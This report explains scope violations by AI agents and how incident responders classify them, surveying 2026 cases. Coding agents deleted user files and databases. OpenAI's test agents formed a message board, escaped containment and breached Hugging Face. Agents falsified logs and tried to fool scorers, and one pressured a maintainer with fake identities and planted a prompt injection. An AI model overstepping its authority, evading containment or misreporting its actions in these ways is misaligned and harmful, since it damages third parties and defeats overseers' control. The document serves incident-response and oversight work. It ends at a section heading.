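# Scope violations by AI agents: what they are and how to classify them as incidents

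## What an AI agent's scope is and when an action falls outside it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command shell, a browser or an email account, that it uses to carry out a task over many steps. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent commits a scope violation when it does something its authorisation did not cover, such as deleting files that nobody asked it to touch or entering a computer system without the owner's permission. In some of these events, people have lost data. Others happened during safety tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions online. Responders disagree about how to classify such events because the same act can be seen as a security breach, a fault in the model's behaviour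 or a failure of the system around the agent, or can be measured by the harm it caused.

### How an agent gets its power to act

A language model on its own only produces text. Software around it, often called a harness, finds the tool requests in that text, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then produces its next request. An agent's permissions, meaning what the software technically lets it do, therefore depend on what the harness will run and what the agent can access with available credentials, such as passwords, access tokens or a stored payment card.

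Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has several such layers. According to OpenAI's documentation, the user sets a sandbox (an isolated environment that separates the agent's actions from other systems), an approval policy and the network access. Under the "Auto" preset, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the working directory without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. In full-access mode, it runs directly on the user's computer. OpenAI also offers "auto-review", in which a second agent grades Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox, taking into account the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. This review is separate from the sandbox's restrictions, and full-access mode can run without either.

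Many agents work through a person's account and inherit that person's permissions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly documented incidents, describes how Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when assigned to fix a bug. The agent bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours.

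An agent can also start subagents to do parts of its job. When the main agent passes a goal down, it may not pass on the limits that came with it. *Agent Authorization Boundaries in Incident Response* (2026), a guide by the consultancy RockCyber, includes figures from MasDrift, a benchmark that ran five models on 600 harmless office tasks. The rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7% in hierarchies one level deep, 19.8% in hierarchies three levels deep, and below 1% in networks of equal agents. But the deep hierarchies also finished the most tasks, 98.6% against about 86% for the networks, which gives builders a reason to keep using them.

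### Four boundaries that "scope" can mean

The word "scope" can refer to the agent's instructions, its permissions, the principal's evident purpose, or the consent of other people whose systems the agent touches. These often coincide, and an ordinary task done well stays within all of them, but in the incidents an action falls within some and outside others.

An agent can go beyond its instruction without meeting any technical barrier. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He had asked only for a search, but the agent was able to make the purchase because his card was stored.

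Conversely, an agent can exceed its permissions in order to carry out its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, describes coding agents that circumvented restrictions while attempting the task the user had set.

Scope is harder to judge by purpose, because an agent can serve a purpose by means that the principal would refuse. In one internal case from the same document, a job on a remote machine could not read its cloud files. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied access tokens to the remote one and restarted the job. This served the user's request to keep the pipeline running, but OpenAI classed it as a use of credentials beyond what the user had authorised.

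A principal cannot authorise an agent to do something that requires a third party's consent unless that party has agreed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during tests and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could not have authorised that entry, because only Hugging Face could consent to it.

An AI agent's scope is the set of actions it is authorised to take for a given task, meaning the actions that those entitled to decide have agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. A scope violation is an action outside that set, whether or not the agent's permissions allowed it. The instruction and the purpose of the task are evidence of what the principal agreed to. Permissions are weaker evidence, because people routinely grant more access than a task needs. If an action needs a third party's consent, the principal's agreement alone does not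 authorise it. People disagree about how far an unstated limit can bind an agent.

Wang and colleagues use a related term, "boundary violation", for an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. They found it in 261 of their 695 incidents, but they counted only publicly reported incidents, so the figure doesn't show how often agents do it. Their category is broader in one respect because it includes bad outputs, such as an image tool lightening an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. It also depends on the user's understanding, whereas under a definition based on authorisation, what the owner of an outside system permits matters too.

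### The Codex deletions of July 2026

Within days of GPT-5.6's release on 9 July, developers reported losing data. Ticong (2026) collected three complaints in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The investor Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files on his Mac after the agent ran a command that permanently deletes files, and he acknowledged that he had switched on full access. Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live production database. The agent wrote that destructive tests run by mistake had caused the loss. Joey Kudish said that the agent finished his task correctly, then began a clean-up he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory, which holds a user's personal files. He recovered from backups.

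Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, gave OpenAI's explanation on 16 July (quoted in Willison, 2026). After investigating "a handful of reports", the company found that the deletions most commonly occurred with full access on and without sandboxing or auto-review. The model would try to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory and then delete `$HOME` itself, which Sottiaux called an honest mistake.

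`$HOME` is a variable that stores the location of the user's home directory. A program that needs temporary space can temporarily point the variable at an empty folder and delete that folder afterwards. If the change fails, or no longer applies when the delete command runs, `$HOME` refers to the real home directory and the command deletes its contents. Sottiaux's statement does not describe individual commands, so this is only the most likely explanation of the error.

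RockCyber later gave a simpler account, in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory and a subagent destroyed most of the home directory. OpenAI's statement mentions no such request and no subagent. Kudish's report does include a subagent, but the user hadn't asked for the clean-up. The closest match is a complaint on OpenAI's forum about an earlier model, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. It describes a student telling Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project directory, after which Codex began wiping the whole C: drive and eventually deleted 700 GB. RockCyber's account probably combines several reports. It still illustrates the problem, because the request covered one folder, the permissions covered the entire disk, and the deletion went beyond the request but stayed within the permissions.

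The deletion was a scope violation on either version, because nobody had authorised the agent to delete a home directory, even though full access permitted it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said that the deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode. It did not argue that a user who turns off every protection has accepted the risk. RockCyber overstates the case by saying the user had never authorised the file access itself. Shumer, at least, had switched it on, but he had not agreed to this use of it.

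### Replit, where the limit was explicit

The Codex users had not told the agent to leave their home directories alone, presumably because it had not occurred to them that they needed to. In July 2025 a company founder did set an explicit limit when he put the coding agent of Replit, a software-building platform, under a freeze on code and actions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures, records that the agent deleted a live production database during the freeze, despite repeated instructions to make no changes. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's own report that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

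"Permission" in that sentence means authorisation. The agent had permission in the technical sense, or the deletion would have failed. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to violate it. This case is therefore the easier one to classify, because no one has to reconstruct what the founder would have wanted. The agent's confession adds little, since the model generated it after the event and the prohibition and the missing database already establish the violation.

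| Case | Instruction | Permissions | Evident purpose | Third-party consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | Exceeded | Respected | Doubtful | Not at issue |
| Copied credentials | Silent on credentials | No barrier reported | Served | Not at issue |
| Codex deletes home directory | Exceeded | Respected | Defeated | Not at issue |
| Replit deletes database | Explicit ban broken | Respected | Defeated | Not at issue |
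| Hugging Face | Exceeded | Circumvented | Defeated | Absent |

### Mistakes, misuse and prompt injection

A mistake inside the task is poor work on something the agent was authorized to do. Wang and colleagues give the example of Lovable, an agent that builds apps, whose task included writing a login check. The check let in the people it should have blocked, and the flaw shipped in more than 170 apps. The Codex deletions were also mistakes, but they affected files outside the task, so they belong in both categories.

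That overlap is common with deletions. In a case from TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Its clean-up followed folder links out of the test area and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The agent broke an explicit limit because it misread what the folders were. In an internal case that OpenAI reported before the public complaints, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed their running processes and force-removed working copies of code. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it.

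Some schemes count only the second kind. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines "overreach" as how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond the user's intended scope. The 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* all involve agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. An honest error with `$HOME` would not qualify, regardless of the damage it caused.

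In misuse, the principal initiates the harmful act. If a user orders an agent to break into a competitor's server and the agent complies, the agent has followed its instructions and the user is mainly to blame. But the competitor never consented, so the user had no right to authorise the break-in. Misuse is therefore also a scope violation when the victim is a third party.

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its principal. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. Kumar and colleagues classify this as demonstrated rather than realised harm because nobody documented a victim. A successful injection usually produces a scope violation, because the principal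 never agreed to what the outsider wanted. But scope violations can also happen without an injection. The registry contains 92 safety failures in which no adversary supplied a trigger, and 87 of them did real harm. All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security benchmark, involve an attacker, so a perfect score would be no evidence that an agent will stay within its scope when there is no attacker.

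### What incident responders do

An incident is an event that an organisation's rules require it to record and respond to. Responders first detect it, through a monitor or a complaint. In triage, they decide what kind of event it is and rank its severity. They then contain the damage, notify the people affected and sometimes a regulator, and afterwards review the causes. The category determines who handles the incident. If the person on duty logs a wiped home directory as a software bug, product engineers fix it in a later release. If they log it as a security incident, the security team preserves the logs and looks for an intruder. If they log it as a model behaviour problem, it goes to researchers who want the record of the agent's reasoning. Severity determines how quickly people respond, so a severe incident may lead to a phone call at night and a minor one to a ticket in a queue.

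Misclassifying an incident at triage can waste the first hours of the response. RockCyber argues that most response plans assume a human attacker or malware working with stolen credentials, and a team that mistakes a scope violation for prompt injection will look for the wrong evidence. Revoking a credential stops the agent that holds it, but another agent with the same valid access can repeat the action. RockCyber recommends checking each action before it runs. In the MasDrift tests, comparing every pending action with the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions for every model, but lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points. Passing an ever narrower policy down the chain of agents lowered completion by up to 36.3 points because it blocked work that the tasks required.

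Some events need more than one kind of expert. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI (2026) worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done inside the two companies' networks. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess how the models had behaved.

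## What agents did in the incidents of 2026 and how responders first read them

The Hugging Face intrusion was one of several scope violations in 2026 that happened while people were testing how well AI models can hack. OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meta each disclosed such a case between 21 July and 5 August. Developers run these tests to learn what an attacker could do with a model, so they usually switch off its cyber classifiers, the filters that stop customers from using it to break into computers. The tester gives the agent a target to attack, but in these cases agents targeted other people's systems, or the people themselves, and the staff on duty had to decide what kind of event it was.

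### The message board inside OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests agents in containers, each a small isolated environment for a single run. Many tasks need software packages, so the company let the containers use Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which ran inside OpenAI's research network. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart therefore shared a service, and many used the same credential for it. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the store became the agents' meeting place and later their main route to the internet.

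On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but it could not reach them. It tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, leaving a file of its own in the store. On 12 May another agent needed a missing protein database. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They posted with a credential OpenAI had given them, so no hacking was needed. Their permissions covered posting, but nobody had authorised agents on unrelated tasks to pool their work.

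On 26 May, agents got onto the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, partly with information from the board. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count this among several chances that OpenAI missed. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI's report mentions no action that followed.

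A month later, on 26 June, some of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. They exploited another flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory, created accounts that would outlast their runs, and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server.

### The decisions of 27 June and 5 July

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep inside the research network. In a port sweep, a program tries a series of network connections to find out which ones work, and intruders often start with a sweep. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

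OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The alert probably looked like a false alarm because it came from a hacking test, which can be expected to produce port sweeps. But the test authorised the agents to attack only their assigned targets, and Artifactory was not one of them. The responders had identified both the board and the stepping stone, so they knew enough to see that this activity was not authorised. They apparently did not know that agents had been administrators of the store since the previous evening.

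The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed the strange activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised account and the plugins that could run commands, took Artifactory offline, and revoked the agents' credentials. By the early hours of 6 July they had a rebuilt version running without the shared credential and with the vulnerable routes blocked. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog and, on 7 July, restarted the cyber evaluations.

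This was formally a security incident, but the remedies were repairs to infrastructure. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about it or understand what the communication between agents meant. Such repairs make sense against a human intruder, who then has to find a new way in from outside. But OpenAI itself was about to start thousands more agents inside the network, and one of the models it used had been in training during the weeks when the board and internet access were available.

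### From the restart to disclosure

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the restarted tests. Roughly 1,200 of them found a new message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

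The repair held for a few hours. The earliest run in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's log records an agent reaching a public website at 00:06 the next morning. The main message board started late on 8 July, and within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but produce information for the rest.

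The agents spent most of this effort cheating on the test, often on tasks that had no proper solution. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the solutions online, and Hugging Face was a place that might host them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This second explanation fits the record better, because the agents had already worked out the answers another way and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it.

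On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose their own files, and so obtained credentials for the company's live systems. That afternoon agents began running commands on the servers. More than 90% of 533 agents already established on the board joined in. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

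The attack was over before OpenAI's responders knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected.

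At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, and responders again traced it to ExploitGym. This time they began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdown, agents broke out of a container onto the host machine and read 956 entries in the service where OpenAI keeps keys and passwords. OpenAI treats this as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face.

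On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in there, and its investigation had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address. The two companies had been investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed the event on 21 July.

### Two labels for two message boards

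In its August report, OpenAI concluded that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and it promised a protocol for escalating misalignment. In September, outsiders found a different message board, and that case showed how much an incident's category could matter.

One incident took place on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit. Fortune (2026) credits its discovery to the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. According to a timeline Willison published, agents began leaving lists of links there on 24 May, and a human moderator removed them on 2 June. From 16 June agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped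 on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but resumed in one last burst at the start of July.

OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode but said it had treated it as a case of misalignment similar to behaviour it had disclosed before, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The company said it had treated the Hugging Face episode as a traditional security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and third parties, and that it had investigated at once and disclosed it the next day. The Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman noted that OpenAI did not say why it had kept the wiki activity quiet for months.

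Both episodes began with agents turning a service they could legitimately reach into a channel that nobody had approved. OpenAI's distinction between them is real, since the agents on Artifactory went on to break into another company, while anyone may edit an open wiki. But the distinction also determined what the public learned, because the case with the security label became public within a day and the other only after outsiders found it. Even for the first case, "the next day" is generous. It counts from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, rather than from 27 June, when its staff saw the message board and let the run continue.

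### Real people as targets at AISI

AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), no agent escaped its sandbox. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

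Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a rough guide at best, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which AISI could have counted as a single violation.

The agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where it could have spread to the project's users. It researched the maintainers, the people who approve changes, and invented several identities to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

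Two other behaviours were directed at other AI systems. An agent wrote a prompt injection, planting instructions where it reasoned that other companies' or people's AI tools might pick them up and obey them. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left behind.

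A maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being vigilant.

AISI's staff learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when a security monitor flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed code change. AISI declared a security incident and cut internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines.

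Like OpenAI's on-call staff a month earlier, these responders knew the alert came from a hacking test, but they did not accept that as an explanation. They had two advantages. Their evidence showed an attack on a stranger's project, whereas the activity OpenAI's staff traced in June was inside the company's own network. OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier had also shown what such an alert could mean.

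The response was quick, but the alert came three days after the agents began acting out of scope on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The security label determined who responded that morning but left open what had gone wrong. AISI has since been analysing the case as a question of both cybersecurity and alignment.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 past evaluation runs in which Claude, its family of models, could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model got into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026.

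All three were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They used an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a malware scanner at a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials collected there to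 get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents by the next. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody triaged any of the three until the July review, when people read the transcripts with the OpenAI case in mind.

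Anthropic first concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", since the models had attacked real systems after being told that everything around them was simulated. A month later, the company moved away from that view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

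The transcripts had not changed in that month, but the August post also covers the AISI case. Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in that case, so a misconfigured connection could not explain what it did. This case may account for part of the revision. The rest seems to come from a closer look at the same conduct, which is some evidence that a first classification can miss half of the problem, even when it is made carefully and without time pressure.

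### Meta's disclosure

Meta's account is the least detailed of the four. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that on 5 August Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reproduces the spokesperson's statement, which attributes the event to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a security vulnerability in the other company's systems. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Meta identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the test as another capture-the-flag exercise.

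Meta did not name the victim. When SiliconANGLE covered the case, Meta was still investigating and planned to release more information. In its statement, Meta explained how the model got online but not why it attacked that particular company, whereas Anthropic explained this for each of its own cases. Without that explanation, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the model mistook a real company for its target or went looking for another way to finish the task.

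### What turned up later

OpenAI's August report described only part of what happened on 13 May. It says that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face access token that day to search for a file. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that agents had also taken over two Hugging Face user accounts on that date and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like an attempt to map the network and find a way in, but they saw no sign that it had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. The report does disclose the use of the token, but it doesn't mention the probing.

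Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this in May. That is possible, but detection alone might not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff saw the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and the tests continued.

OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' malicious activity on RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after the Nightingale collective had found it, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by The Straits Times. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found unauthorised actions on a dozen more websites. The researchers attributed these to OpenAI's agents based on traces left on the sites, which are weaker evidence than the company's own logs. The sites in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* include a high-school teacher's chemistry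 pages and the personal sites of Polish technology workers, where agents had left data for other agents to collect.

OpenAI told Satter and Seetharaman that it had found no other incident that matched the one at Hugging Face in severity or scale, but it did not directly answer the question of how many sites its agents had used. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal asked the company for a list of every case in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised.

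### How far the record can be trusted

The four disclosed cases all come from hacking tests, and the fullest accounts describe agents running without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI's agents, for instance, ran without the system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and auto-review that its products use. OpenAI measured how readily a model compromises systems outside the test during ExploitGym, and found that the production Codex harness and system prompt reduced this tendency to less than 1% of its level under research conditions. Those experiments are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but they are a good reason not to treat the rates in these incidents as rates for everyday use. Scope violations also occur outside testing, since the Codex deletions happened to ordinary users of a released product.

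Self-reporting is a larger problem. Each of the main accounts comes from the organisation whose models or tests were involved, and that organisation decided how far back to look and what to publish. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pointed out that, because reporting is voluntary, he could not know whether the OpenAI incident was unprecedented (quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). For the same reason, the number of incidents each company reports does not show whose agents behave worst. Anthropic's total, for example, partly reflects its decision to search 141,006 runs.

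Only the Hugging Face attack had an outside investigation by the end of August, and OpenAI set its terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the company's premises, worked on seven agreed questions and could study events from 26 June to 13 July. The Indian Express describes the scope as a single week, which is close in practice because virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment. They also write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

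Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and the investigators did not have time to read the material themselves. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. These agents made errors that took time to catch and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous". Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

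Even so, their evidence about what the agents did is fairly strong, because they could check the messages on the board against the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The agreed terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the company's own account is the only detailed one of why an evaluation kept running on 27 June and what responders understood on 5 July, and there is no similar check on it.

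## The case for classifying scope violations as security breaches

Hugging Face's security team handled the July intrusion much as it would have handled any other. It detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI's security team got in touch, according to *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026). The attackers had used stolen credentials and zero-day exploits, which target flaws the software's maker does not yet know about (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). A criminal gang could have used the same methods. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

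The victim of a scope violation can therefore often recognise a breach (unauthorised access to a computer system or its data, or damage to either) long before anyone can explain it. The victim's own logs record the entry, but whoever ran the agent holds its instructions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before and between its actions. If Hugging Face had needed to know why the agents were there before classifying the event, it would have had to wait a week.

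Standard definitions of security incidents and breaches are broad enough to cover many scope violations. Under the US Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, incidents include violations of security policies or acceptable use policies, and NIST, the US standards institute, uses that definition in the 2025 revision of its incident-response guidance. An agent that copies access tokens to a machine its user never mentioned has probably violated such a policy, even though nobody attacked anything. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a security failure that leads to the accidental loss or destruction of personal data is also a breach, and the organisation usually has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the authority. If the live database that a developer lost to Codex in July held European customers' records, its owner may have had a notifiable breach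 without any attacker. These definitions serve companies better than individuals, because a person working alone on a laptop has no acceptable use policy for an agent to violate.

Security teams also have people on call and practice in exchanging warnings with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) to draw on cybersecurity in particular, because threat intelligence is more mature in that field. The Forum distinguishes voluntary information sharing, which can be informal and ongoing, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. Calling something a breach tends to trigger incident reporting.

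Like the German wiki episode, another case without a security label took months to become public. On 25 May, OpenAI discovered that a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county had found an exposed API key, which programs use to identify themselves, and had used it without authorisation. The model still could not get the figures, so it made some up. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI published the case in September as one of six examples of misalignment, its term for models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI labelled a security incident, also began with working credentials that somebody had left exposed in public. The consequences were far worse at Hugging Face, but the owner of either credential would call its use unauthorised access.

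### An ordinary breach and a scope violation compared

| | Ordinary breach by an outsider | Scope violation by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A stranger, often never identified | An agent that somebody started for a task; an outsider only to third parties |
| Credentials | Usually stolen or guessed | Stolen, found in public, or issued to the agent |
| Software flaw | Common, but unnecessary with a working password | Present at Hugging Face; none needed for the Codex deletions |
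| Warning signs | Port sweeps, odd logins, data leaving the network | The same if the agent hacks; few if it uses its own access |
| Containment | Block the intruder, revoke credentials, repair the flaw | The same, plus stopping other agents on the same task or model |
| Evidence | System and network logs | The same, plus prompts, tool calls, approvals and reasoning |
| Who must know | Affected customers, regulators, sometimes police | The same, plus the model's developer |

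The columns match closely for a third party whose systems an agent has entered, but poorly for a principal whose agent did damage with access the principal had given it.

The standard response to an intruder has already fallen short on containment. OpenAI's repair of Artifactory in early July contained new agents for only a few hours. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, a template for incident responders, also falls short. In the worst cases, responders activate a kill switch, cut the agent off from the network and preserve the logs. But the kill command takes the identifier of a single agent, and about 1,200 agents had found the second message board at OpenAI. Responders need a way to stop every run of the task that is producing the behaviour.

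After a scope violation, records of the agent's reasoning and of who asked for what are the only way to tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one. An ordinary breach investigation can proceed without such records. Under Microsoft's template, responders keep policy decisions, the agent's identity and any human approvals for the length of the investigation plus three years, but the default for traces of the policy checks is 90 days. That may be too short, since the earliest of Anthropic's three test incidents dated from April and nobody found it until late July. A team that learns of an event that late may have the approvals but not the traces.

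### How well the insider category fits

Insider misuse is the closest match to a scope violation among the categories security teams already use. An insider has a valid account, knows where things are and often doesn't need to exploit a flaw. Anthropic made this comparison in a June 2025 study subtitled "How LLMs could be insider threats". Security teams count both careless and malicious employees as insider risks, so the category can include an agent that deletes a home directory by mistake.

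The usual security defences also apply fairly well to scope violations. An organisation can give each agent only the access its task needs, require a second person to approve dangerous changes, and monitor for unusual behaviour. Amazon already required a second sign-off when its agent Kiro bypassed it, which suggests that the control was sound in principle but the software did not enforce it on the account Kiro was using.

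The comparison with a human insider becomes weaker once the investigation starts. Investigators interview a human insider, establish a motive and may pass the case to a manager or the police. An agent's later answers are newly generated text, and disciplining it is meaningless. But investigators may have the agent's chain of thought from the time, which no employee leaves behind. They need to check that record too, because OpenAI's agents had falsified part of their own action logs in some of the transcripts.

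Dismissing an employee removes that person's access and knowledge, but another copy of the same model can continue a stopped agent's work. An agent is also an insider only from its principal's point of view. To Hugging Face, the agents were outsiders with stolen credentials, and its staff had no control over how OpenAI had set up the agents' access. The insider category is useful for deciding what an agent may reach and what to watch for, but it needs substantial changes before a team can use it to run an investigation.

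### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

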